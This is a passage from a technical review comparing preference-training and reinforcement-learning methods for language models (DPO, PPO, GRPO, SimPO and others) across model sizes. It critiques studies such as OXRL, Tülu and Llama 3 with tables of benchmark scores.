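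Other evidence suggests that the online advantage grows with model size, at least among small models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that online reinforcement learning was slightly behind the best offline methods at 0.5 billion parameters but ahead of them at 1.5 billion. A weak policy writes few correct answers to learn from, as with PPO on code. The online advantage could therefore grow and then shrink as models get larger, but no single experiment covers the whole range of sizes.

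### When new responses help

New responses matter less when the starting model already writes good ones. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with tasks whose reward depended only on response length. In one task, shorter was always better, so the SFT model rarely wrote the best responses. In another, the best length was the dataset average, which the SFT model already produced often.

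PPO improved faster with fresher responses when shorter responses earned higher rewards, but freshness made little difference when average-length responses earned the highest rewards. The benefit of fresh responses grew in a harder version of the first task, where most of the preference data came from very short responses, unlike those of the SFT model.

DPO and PPO updates both include a *negative gradient*, which lowers the probability of bad responses, while SFT on the chosen responses has none. In the same study, even with fixed data, DPO did much better than this kind of SFT when shorter responses were better, but about the same when average length was best.

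DPO on new responses, which combines the two ingredients, beat both PPO and offline DPO in the two tasks that rewarded short responses. All the methods tied in the average-length task. PPO also combines the two ingredients, so its loss gave it no advantage here. Tajwar and colleagues caution that DPO on new responses would not always beat PPO. A reward for length is also much simpler than human preferences.

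These results suggest that online training would have a smaller advantage for larger SFT models on the same task if those models already give good responses a higher probability. Tajwar and colleagues did not test this by varying model size. They found that in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO lowered the probability of both responses in a pair, but in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it raised the probability of the chosen response. The paired responses also differed more in the Mistral experiment, so model size may not be the reason.

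Online training can also fail when good responses are too rare. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) tested whether models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters would answer from a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned. The starting models seldom did, and GRPO improved their use of the text by at most 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO came close to a perfect score on questions like those in its training data. That similarity helped DPO, but its fixed pairs also already contained the answers that GRPO would have had to discover.

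### How old the responses can be

Expensive hardware sits idle while training waits for the latest version of a policy to generate responses. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested how much performance each method loses when its responses come from an older version. The tests used Pythia models on Reddit summarisation, with a larger reward model in place of human judges.

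In each round, the policy generated enough summaries for N updates, then trained on them before generating more. With N = 1, every update used responses from the current policy. With N = 64, the last update in a round used responses from a policy 63 updates old. A run had 256 updates, so even this extreme setting included four rounds of new responses and was closer to iterative DPO than to standard DPO.

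PPO was the best method at N = 1, but its win rate fell as N grew, as did RLOO's. Online DPO kept much more of its performance and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at N = 64. The results suggest that the contrast between a chosen and a rejected response helped online DPO, not just the extra summary. Online DPO used two summaries per prompt while the others used one, but SFT on the better of two summaries also declined. Online DPO thus overtook PPO as the data became older, although both trained on responses from the policy throughout.

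Noukhovitch and colleagues then ran online DPO with policies of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and a fixed reward model. Larger policies lost less performance when trained on old responses, and at 2.8 billion even N = 64 came close to the best result. Enlarging the reward model did not have this effect, though it let the policy reach the same win rate with less KL divergence. The policy-size result fits Tang and colleagues' experiment with shuffled data, where larger policies also handled responses from other stages of training better. Noukhovitch and colleagues did not repeat the size experiment with PPO, so their results don't show whether DPO's advantage on old data grows or shrinks with scale.

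Part of PPO's decline may depend on the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and found that the highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes. Going from 4 updates to 16 would therefore require cutting the learning rate to about a quarter. If PPO behaves like GRPO in this respect, testing it at only one learning rate could understate its ability to use old data.

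Later reinforcement-learning methods also handle old responses better. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) reports no overall drop in performance for a 1.5-billion-parameter model when GRPO refreshed its sampling model only every ten iterations. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps old by reducing the learning rate whenever a few responses began to dominate the updates.

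### Online DPO against GRPO and PPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and GRPO on a more recent model, the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to general requests. Each task used the same labeling method in every run, so the DPO runs differed mainly in how often the policy generated new responses.

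| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge | ArenaHard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new responses every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on every benchmark, by as much as 30 points on AlpacaEval 2. The training responses did not have to be completely fresh. DPO scored 58.9 on Math500 with the sampling model refreshed only every 100 updates, although that interval made training on general requests unstable.

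GRPO and online DPO scored within a point of each other on the two mathematics benchmarks. On general requests, which one scored higher depended on the benchmark and the judge. Online DPO was 7.9 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2, while GRPO was 3.9 points ahead on ArenaHard with GPT-4o as the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried a DPO loss that used every pairing of correct and incorrect answers, and then combined that loss with GRPO's. Neither substantially changed the mathematics results.

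The two losses have more in common than their formulas suggest. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, both build their updates from differences between a correct and an incorrect response. If m of K responses are correct and n are incorrect, GRPO's update is

(√(mn) / K) × (average gradient for correct responses − average gradient for incorrect ones)

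where each gradient is the direction that raises a response's log-probability. With eight responses, the multiplier is 0.5 when four are correct and about 0.33 when only one is. DPO instead weights each pair by how badly the policy orders it. The different weights can still lead to different policies, but when both methods draw new responses from the same policy, they at least learn from the same kind of comparison.

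GRPO and PPO do not always perform alike, so a tie between online DPO and GRPO does not guarantee a tie with PPO. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trained models to call software tools in several languages. With the same rewards and training budget, the models made the correct call 66.9% of the time with GRPO and 58.4% with PPO. *AgentArk* (2026) found the two methods within a point of each other on reasoning tasks, with PPO usually slightly ahead.

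Noukhovitch and colleagues compare the two methods more directly on GSM8K, where a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.2% with online DPO and 50.3% with PPO. The PPO figure came from another team's paper, and with 1,319 test problems the difference is only about one standard error.

This table shows how much of the reinforcement-learning method's lead remains when DPO also gets new responses. The *REBEL* rows use iterative DPO and the others use online DPO. A negative number means DPO was ahead.

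| Comparison | Lead over offline DPO | Lead over DPO with new responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Reddit summaries, 1.4 billion (*REBEL*) | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| PPO, Reddit summaries, 2.8 billion (*REBEL*) | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| GRPO, Math500, 8 billion (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| GRPO, AlpacaEval 2, 8 billion (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 22.0 | −7.9 |
| GRPO, ArenaHard, 8 billion (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 16.1 | 3.9 |

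Training DPO on new responses removed at least half of PPO's lead in every row, and all of it in two. Across the wider literature, neither method consistently leads when DPO uses new responses. PPO led iterative DPO on code in the Tsinghua study, while online DPO led PPO on Reddit summaries in the comparison of seventeen algorithms. Neither *REBEL* nor the Tsinghua study shows a clear trend in PPO's lead over iterative DPO as model size increases.

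## Eight methods from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters: the OXRL study of 2026

Dozens of direct methods can train a model on fixed preference pairs, and papers introducing a new one usually report that it beats DPO. Comparing the methods on a small model takes less compute, but it helps developers choose one for a large model only if the ranking stays the same. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li tested this with about 240 training runs on models of four sizes. The worst direct method at 1.5 billion parameters was the best at 7 billion.

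Li compared eight methods: SFT, four direct methods (DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO) and three versions of GRPO. The GRPO versions ran only on the two smaller models, because each run needed two GPUs. The study tests whether rankings of training methods in general hold across model sizes. It does not test whether DPO or PPO is better, because it did not include PPO.

### Shared code and the SimPO loss

Differences between codebases complicate many comparisons, including the one between the two PPO scores on Reddit summaries, which were ten points apart. Li avoided this problem by running every method in one framework, OXRL. The methods share the code for loading models, feeding in data and testing, and only the loss is specific to each method.

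All runs started from instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters and used the 7,473 training problems of the maths benchmark GSM8K. The direct methods learned from pairs of model-written solutions, while SFT used the dataset's reference solutions. The listed settings imply short runs of about 150 updates, with eight problems in each.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) does not need pairs. It takes single responses labelled desirable or undesirable and moves each one's log-ratio up or down relative to a baseline. SimPO (simple preference optimization) keeps the pairs but drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define its loss as

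L_SimPO = −log σ((β / |y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β / |y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a target margin. SimPO thus compares the average log-probability per token in the two responses. Without the division by length, a long response would score badly merely for having more tokens. Removing the division cut a Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 11.9%, after the benchmark's correction for response length.

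Suppose the average log-probability is −0.5 for the chosen response and −0.9 for the rejected one, with β = 2 and γ = 1. The expression inside σ is 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, and the loss is about 0.80. The policy already favours the chosen response, but the loss still pushes fairly hard to widen the gap until it passes γ/β, here 0.5 per token.

Meng and colleagues dropped the reference model because a language model generates text using only its own probabilities. DPO can raise the chosen response's log-ratio above the rejected one's while leaving the chosen response less probable per token than the rejected one. In their experiments, this happened in almost half of the training pairs that the DPO policy's log-ratios ordered correctly.

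### From last place to first

Li's main measure counts a GSM8K answer as correct only if the model writes it in the expected format. These are the accuracies in per cent, without two versions of GRPO that did badly:

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
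| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

SGRPO, a version of GRPO that computes its loss token by token, came first at 1.5 billion parameters. SFT, IPO, KTO, DPO and SimPO followed in that order. At 7 billion the order was SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO and SFT. SimPO went from 15.7 points behind SFT to 9.4 points ahead of it. Li describes the ordering as completely reversed, which is true except that IPO stayed ahead of KTO.

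SimPO was also last at 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, so a developer who had tested all three smaller sizes would have rejected the method that ranked first at 7 billion.

The choice among versions of GRPO mattered more than the choice among most direct methods. At 1.5 billion parameters, GSPO, which computes its loss over whole responses, scored 39.6%, about 18 points below SGRPO. CISPO, which clips updates differently, scored 5.2%, far below the starting model. Li reports that the CISPO run clipped 73% to 85% of its updates and produced invalid KL values, so the run failed and is poor evidence about the method.

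### How much of the reversal is answer format

Li concludes that model scale caused the reversal, citing in part a 67.9-point rise in DPO's score between 3 and 7 billion parameters when both models used the same kind of training. But the starting models' scores rose by 65.1 points, from 10.7% to 75.8%, before any of this training, so the gain from DPO itself grew by only about 2.7 points.

A better comparison uses each method's gain over the starting model. In the runs with matched training, SFT's gain fell from 7.4 points at 3 billion parameters to 0.6 at 7 billion, while DPO's rose from 5.3 to 8.0. SimPO went from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 10.0. The order still changed, but much less than the jump in raw scores suggests.

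The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored far below the one half its size, which is unlikely to reflect its ability at arithmetic. Li also scored the responses with a more lenient rule that accepts answers in other formats, which gave the 3-billion model 62.9%. A perfect lenient score at 7 billion would be only 37 points higher, so at least 28 of the 65 points that the starting model gained from 3 to 7 billion under the stricter rule must come from answer format.

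Whether training helped the 3-billion-parameter model depends on the scoring rule. SFT raised its strict score by 7 points but lowered its lenient score by 19, to 44.3%. DPO and SimPO lowered the lenient score further, to 42.9% and 40.6%.

These are the strict and lenient scores at the two sizes where the rankings differ most. The scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter model come from an earlier set of runs than the scores in the first table.

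| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 1.5 billion, lenient | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

On the lenient measure, DPO ranks first of five at 7 billion parameters and SimPO ranks fourth. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO on the strict measure is about 1.4 standard errors, if the two results are independent. DPO's four-point lead on the lenient measure is about 2.8 standard errors. Li recommends SimPO for models of this size, but these figures support DPO at least as strongly.

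Li takes SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of unusually good formatting. But a strict rule would not normally find more correct answers than a lenient one. This can happen if the model gives its answer in the right format and then keeps writing, and the lenient rule picks up a later number instead. In that case the gap would reflect rambling as well as good formatting.

Part of the reversal remains when the rule changes. On both measures, SFT is first among these five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and last at 7 billion, while DPO moves from fourth to second or first. But SFT was trained on the reference solutions and DPO on model-written ones. If each model wrote its own pairs, DPO's data would have improved with model size while SFT's stayed the same. The reversal could therefore reflect the training data as much as the loss.

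### Adapters and worked examples

Li trained all the weights of the three smaller models but used low-rank adapters (LoRA) for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices and is added to a frozen weight matrix. Li used rank 16, so an adapter for a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix has 128,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. This saves memory but limits how the model can change, so LoRA rather than model size might have changed the ranking.

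To check whether LoRA was the cause, Li also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with it. SimPO remained last, and the scores barely differed from those with full training. This is evidence against LoRA as the cause, but Li lacked the hardware to test full training at 7 billion parameters.

Two of the three LoRA scores are also identical to full-training scores. SimPO scored 6.90% both ways, and SFT scored 18.04% both with LoRA and in the first full-training run. This is suspicious because two procedures that change different weights would rarely give the same number of correct answers twice. Someone should repeat this check before relying on it.

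The test prompts also changed with size. Li gave the 0.5-billion model no worked examples and the 1.5- and 7-billion models eight, but does not report how many the 3-billion model got. Worked examples show a model how to format its answer. If the 3-billion model had none, that could explain much of its trouble with the strict rule.

### One learning rate and one β

Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method, β = 0.1 for every direct method, and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. Li defends the settings for the DPO variants as "each method's published default", but SimPO's differ greatly from those Meng and colleagues used when they introduced it. In their four original setups, they set β to 2.0 or 2.5 and γ between 0.3 and 1.6, and they later used β = 10 and γ = 3. Their learning rates ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, so Li's was at the top of their range.

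The ratio γ/β is the target gap in average log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected responses. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.8 across the SimPO paper's setups. In Li's settings it was 5, which would make the chosen response's tokens typically e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the rejected one's. Training could bring few pairs of maths solutions close to this gap without seriously damaging the model.

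SimPO weights each pair by σ(γ − βm), where m is the current gap. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27 as m rises from 0 to 1. With Li's settings it falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, so training still pushes almost as hard on pairs the model has already learned. As with DPO on very similar pairs, this can also make the correct solutions less probable. SimPO's poor results on the small models may therefore be due more to these settings than to the method.

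This does not explain why the same settings did well at 7 billion parameters. A larger model trained with LoRA may tolerate them better, but testing that would require tuning SimPO at each size. The closest evidence is in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, where Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned SimPO on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The best β at both sizes was 20, which was the highest they tried and 200 times Li's value.

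β has a different effect in each loss, so using one value for every method does not treat them equally. At the start of training with β = 0.1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the difference in log-ratios is −0.05 for DPO and −10 for IPO. Li's optimiser, AdamW, rescales the updates, which offsets much of this difference, but the two losses still behave differently later in training.

In DPO, β sets the strength of the constraint and also scales the size of each update, as Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. In experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and plain gradient descent, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the final KL divergence from 0.54 to 0.83 per token, as expected. But at a β of 0.0005, the updates were so small that the policy hardly changed. A comparison at one β and one learning rate can therefore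 test one method at its best and another before it has learned much.

### Seeds, variants and other benchmarks

Li repeated runs with several random seeds, which normally change details such as the order of the training data, but a bug kept the seed from reaching the component that orders the data. At 1.5 billion parameters, three DPO runs with different seeds all scored exactly 51.18%.

Li found the bug, disclosed it and retrained SFT and the four direct methods at this size with three working seeds each. The order did not change, but some scores did. DPO's new runs scored between 48.2% and 49.6%, all below its original score. SimPO's scored between 36.9% and 41.1%, compared with 43.4% originally.

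Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after the fix, so that ranking rests on effectively one run per method. SimPO's mean at 1.5 billion parameters fell by 4.8 points when Li added working seeds. A drop less than half as large would erase its lead over DPO at 7 billion.

Li also trained 20 versions of DPO, including the original, at 1.5 billion parameters with five seeds each. Comparing 19 variants with DPO gives 19 chances of a false positive, so Li used a stricter significance threshold of 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which combines SFT with a preference loss, scored 4.1 points above DPO, but its p-value of 0.013 did not meet that threshold. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

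From this, Li concludes that the choice of loss function is worth only about one point, far less than model scale. The experiment could easily have missed larger gains. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. For two methods with that much variation, the standard error of the difference between their means is

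2.27 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.4 points

so a one-point difference is smaller than the noise. At Li's threshold, an 80% chance of detection would require a true difference of nearly 8 points. The results rule out a large improvement from most of the variants, but a developer would care about an improvement of three or four points, and the experiment cannot exclude one.

The source of the variation is also unclear. Li reports that 12 of the 20 versions ended with identical losses on all five seeds, yet the accuracy of every version varied. Li tested the models by always choosing the most probable next token, so identical models should have had nearly identical scores. SPPO's results are also odd, because its loss rose to 84, a sign of failed training, while its average accuracy was 2.8 points above DPO's.

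The methods scored almost the same on other benchmarks. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, a set of competition problems. SimPO rose to second place on MATH and SGRPO fell to fourth, but this order means very little because the standard error of a difference is about 0.9 points with 5,000 problems.

Li also tested the models on three benchmarks of science and common sense. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged 59.0% to 59.5%, and the starting model 59.3%. At 7 billion parameters the range was 68.4% to 69.1%. Li infers that the choice of method is irrelevant outside the training task. The data better support a narrower explanation, that a short course of school maths hardly changed these abilities, so the benchmarks could not show a difference between the methods. When the Allen Institute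 trained on broad preference data, DPO and PPO differed by several points on truthfulness and coding.

### Direct methods after careful tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues put far more effort into tuning than Li did. They compared eight direct methods, trying at least six values of β for each and up to four learning rates, and used about 651 GPU-days. Li's whole study took about 235 GPU-hours, or 10 GPU-days, on faster hardware.

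DPO's best β varied with the model and task, so a shared β can distort a comparison. With Llama models trained on UltraFeedback, the best β was 0.01 at 3 billion parameters and 0.003 at 8 billion. With the 7-billion Qwen model on mathematics, it was 0.1, more than 30 times the value for the 8-billion Llama model.

The researchers divided the methods into two groups. Pairwise methods, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the difference between the scores of the two responses. Pointwise methods push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 after SFT and preference training on maths solutions:

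| Method | GSM8K, 7 billion | GSM8K, 14 billion | Six-benchmark average, 7 billion | Six-benchmark average, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.8 | 71.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 83.0 | 87.3 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 82.4 | 86.6 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| ORPO | 83.0 | 86.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| SimPO | 78.9 | 85.9 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| Average of four pointwise methods | 81.0 | 86.4 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

SimPO was last among the pairwise methods in every column and the worst of all eight methods on GSM8K at 7 billion parameters. This contradicts its first place in Li's strict ranking for the same model family and size. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues started from base models rather than instruction-tuned ones and used different training problems. With careful tuning, SimPO still showed no sign of overtaking DPO on mathematics at 7 billion parameters.

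SimPO does better on chat. It scored 21.5% on ArenaHard with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the highest of the eight methods, against 19.0% for DPO. Meng and colleagues found the same contrast between tasks with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their setups, but on GSM8K it was less than a point ahead in two of them and more than five points behind in the other two. In those last two setups, the better method depended on the task even though model size stayed the same.

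Better preference labels narrowed some of these differences. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to label the pairs for Llama 3, DPO matched SimPO on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate, where it had trailed by 2.6 points. They conclude that strong starting models and good data make the algorithms more alike. But SimPO's lead on the length-controlled scores grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points, which does not fit that conclusion.

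The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods seems to depend on model size. On the six maths benchmarks, it grew from 0.8 points at 7 billion parameters to 1.5 at 14 billion. On chat, the two groups overlapped at 3 billion, but at 8 billion every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on ArenaHard. There are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, so a perfect split in the predicted direction would occur by chance one time in 70.

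Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that model capacity explains the difference. Some prompts lead a model to give both responses high scores. A pairwise loss is unaffected by this shared part of the scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the model to remove it, which uses capacity that could have gone into ordering difficult pairs. A very small model cannot do either well, and a very large one can do both. In a toy experiment with tiny networks, the gap between the two losses was clear with three hidden units and disappeared above four.

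If this is right, the gap between two methods can open and then close as models grow, so a trend over two or three sizes would not reliably predict the result at the next. There is less evidence from real models. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters. That is consistent with the idea that easy tasks hide differences between methods, but any group of methods will have similar win rates so close to 100%.

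The steps before preference training also affect how methods compare. In *KTO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, whether SFT came first affected how KTO compared with DPO more than a 30-fold change in model size did. With SFT first, KTO performed about as well as DPO from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, it beat DPO with Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion.

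In Li's runs, KTO was 2.1 points ahead of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and 3.6 points behind at 7 billion. But Meng and colleagues found that the ranking also changed between tasks when model size was nearly constant. DPO beat KTO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups, while KTO beat DPO on GSM8K in three. Meng and colleagues also tuned both methods, so their evidence that the ranking depends on the task is stronger than Li's evidence that it depends on model size.

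### PPO on very small models

Parameter count may also be a proxy for something more specific, such as how well the starting model already writes. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) tested this idea with PPO in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*. They trained five models of 70 to 410 million parameters on each of three text collections: simple children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia articles. They did not run DPO, so their results only address when PPO helps.

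Haque and colleagues measured fluency by the SFT model's perplexity, the exponential of its average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. PPO raised the average reward by more than 0.2 in five of the 15 combinations of model and text, and in all five the SFT model's perplexity was below 20. The researchers conclude that PPO needs a fluent starting model and an informative reward, and that these matter more than model size.

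The Wikipedia results show this most clearly. A 410-million-parameter Pythia model had a perplexity of 25.4, and PPO lowered its reward by 1.04. A slightly smaller SmolLM2 model, with 360 million parameters, had a perplexity of 16.7, and PPO raised its reward by 0.27. Both changes were statistically significant.

However, low perplexity did not guarantee improvement. Three models had perplexities below 20 on news articles, and PPO improved none of them. The effect of fluency is also hard to separate from that of text type, because four of the five gains came from the children's stories, where perplexity was lowest. On those stories, the gain in reward also rose with every increase in parameter count, so model size could explain those results just as well as fluency.

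The rewards are weak evidence of better writing. To make preference pairs, the researchers damaged good passages by cutting them short, shuffling their sentences or swapping in text from another passage. They then used the resulting reward models both to train the policies and to estimate how often PPO's responses would win, so a policy that had learned to exploit its reward model would still score well.

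Software faults caused some of PPO's failures on small models. In some versions of a widely used training library, LoRA adapters stay frozen during PPO, so training runs without an error but the policy never changes. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, low-precision arithmetic could also make PPO's probability ratios exceed a million. Haque and colleagues fixed both problems and completed all 15 runs. Without those fixes, a researcher could easily have concluded that PPO does not work on small models.

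## What developers of large open models chose

Most of the comparisons so far used policies with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest policy had 34 billion. Developers of open-weight models have trained much larger ones, including a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, and described their methods in technical reports. Several of them chose DPO for preference training. Their results show that DPO works at this scale, but provide much less evidence about whether PPO would have worked better.

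### Tülu 2: DPO at 70 billion parameters

The Allen Institute's Tülu 2 models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) chose DPO because it was simple to implement, and in *Camels in a Changing Climate* they describe the 70-billion-parameter model as the first stable use of DPO at that size. They trained on UltraFeedback with settings copied from Zephyr, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter run took about a week on 512 TPU cores.

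These are the changes in score, in points, from SFT to DPO. AlpacaEval is the predecessor of AlpacaEval 2 and also uses GPT-4 as the judge. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

| Model size | AlpacaEval | TydiQA | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | +11.2 | −1.9 | +2.4 |
| 13 billion | +10.6 | −13.5 | +0.1 |
| 70 billion | +8.5 | −17.8 | −1.7 |

(The paper lists the first average as +1.6, but its seven scores give +2.4.)

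The drop at 70 billion parameters comes entirely from TydiQA. Across the other six benchmarks, DPO raised the average by 3.1, 2.4 and 1.0 points as model size increased. The gains may have shrunk partly because the largest model already won 86.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons before DPO. GPT-4 also labelled the training pairs, which may have inflated the AlpacaEval gains.

Nathan Lambert, a co-author, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* that the team "really only ran one run" at 70 billion parameters. It kept the model from the third pass over the data "for mostly vibes reasons". The published results compare DPO only with SFT, so they don't rank DPO against PPO. They do show that settings from a 7-billion-parameter model can work at ten times the size.

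### Llama 3: a claim without scores

Meta chose DPO over PPO for its Llama 3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta tried both methods and found that DPO needed less compute on its large models and gave better results, most of all on tests of instruction following such as IFEval. IFEval uses a program to check whether a response obeys constraints such as a word limit.

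Meta's one-sentence statement is the most prominent in favour of DPO at large scale. Meta gives no scores for the comparison and does not specify the size of the models, PPO's reward model or how much tuning each method received. In the Allen Institute's 2024 study, by contrast, PPO led DPO by 5.6 points on instruction following with Llama 3 8B. The two teams used different data and benchmarks, so both results could be correct.

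Meta's final recipe also differed a good deal from standard DPO: it was a form of iterative DPO with human labels. In each of six rounds, annotators compared responses from recent models, and Meta then trained with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons.

Meta also changed the DPO loss in two ways. First, it excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the standard loss pushes their probability up and down at once, and Meta found that this could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. Second, Meta added an SFT term on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep that response from becoming less probable. If the DPO that beat PPO already had these improvements, the result is weak evidence about standard DPO.

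The claim about compute is easier to believe. A 405-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 810 gigabytes, more than ten 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. PPO with four networks of that size would need over three terabytes for the weights alone. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. Because the preference pairs are fixed, developers can compute the reference model's probabilities once before training, save them, and remove the model from memory.

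Meta still trained a reward model after choosing DPO. It typically sampled 10 to 30 responses to each prompt and used the highest-scoring one for SFT. With DPO, Meta avoided having to run sampling, scoring and updating together in one loop.

### Tülu 3: a small comparison behind three large models

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published actual scores for both methods. Their models start from Llama 3.1 and have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They first compared several methods on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT model:

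| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. It resembles SimPO but keeps the reference model. It also needs a larger β. For a 50-token response, a β of 5 has the same effect as a β of 0.1 in standard DPO.

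Lambert and colleagues chose the length-normalised version of DPO, the only method that beat the SFT model. But its best score came from six runs, while PPO had two and standard DPO had one. The median of its six scores is about 55.5, the same as PPO's better result. Training for one pass over the data instead of three raised its score by 3.9 points, and standard DPO was run only with three. The table is therefore better evidence that tuning matters than that any one method is superior.

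Later in the project, Lambert and colleagues ran a more careful comparison. They trained a reward model on the preference pairs used for DPO, then ran PPO on the same prompts with several values of β. PPO's average scores were slightly lower than DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about four hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. They had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and thought that more compute or tuning could well have improved PPO. They chose DPO because it was more economical.

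The paper does not give the size of the model in this test, but the running time suggests 8 billion parameters. The final 8-billion-parameter DPO run took 10 hours on 8 GPUs, while the 70-billion-parameter run took 19 hours on 64. The developers therefore seem to have chosen DPO for the larger models based on a small-model comparison, assuming that its result would carry over.

At 70 billion parameters, the effect of raising DPO's learning rate depended on the preference data. Raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ improved the average score from 71.2 to 72.7 with one data mixture, but lowered it from 74.4 to 71.1 with the mixture the team finally used. Both changes are larger than the 0.7-point average gap between PPO and DPO that the Allen Institute found in 2024. Meta used a DPO learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 50 times the rate Lambert and colleagues used at 405 billion parameters, although the loss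 functions also differed.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

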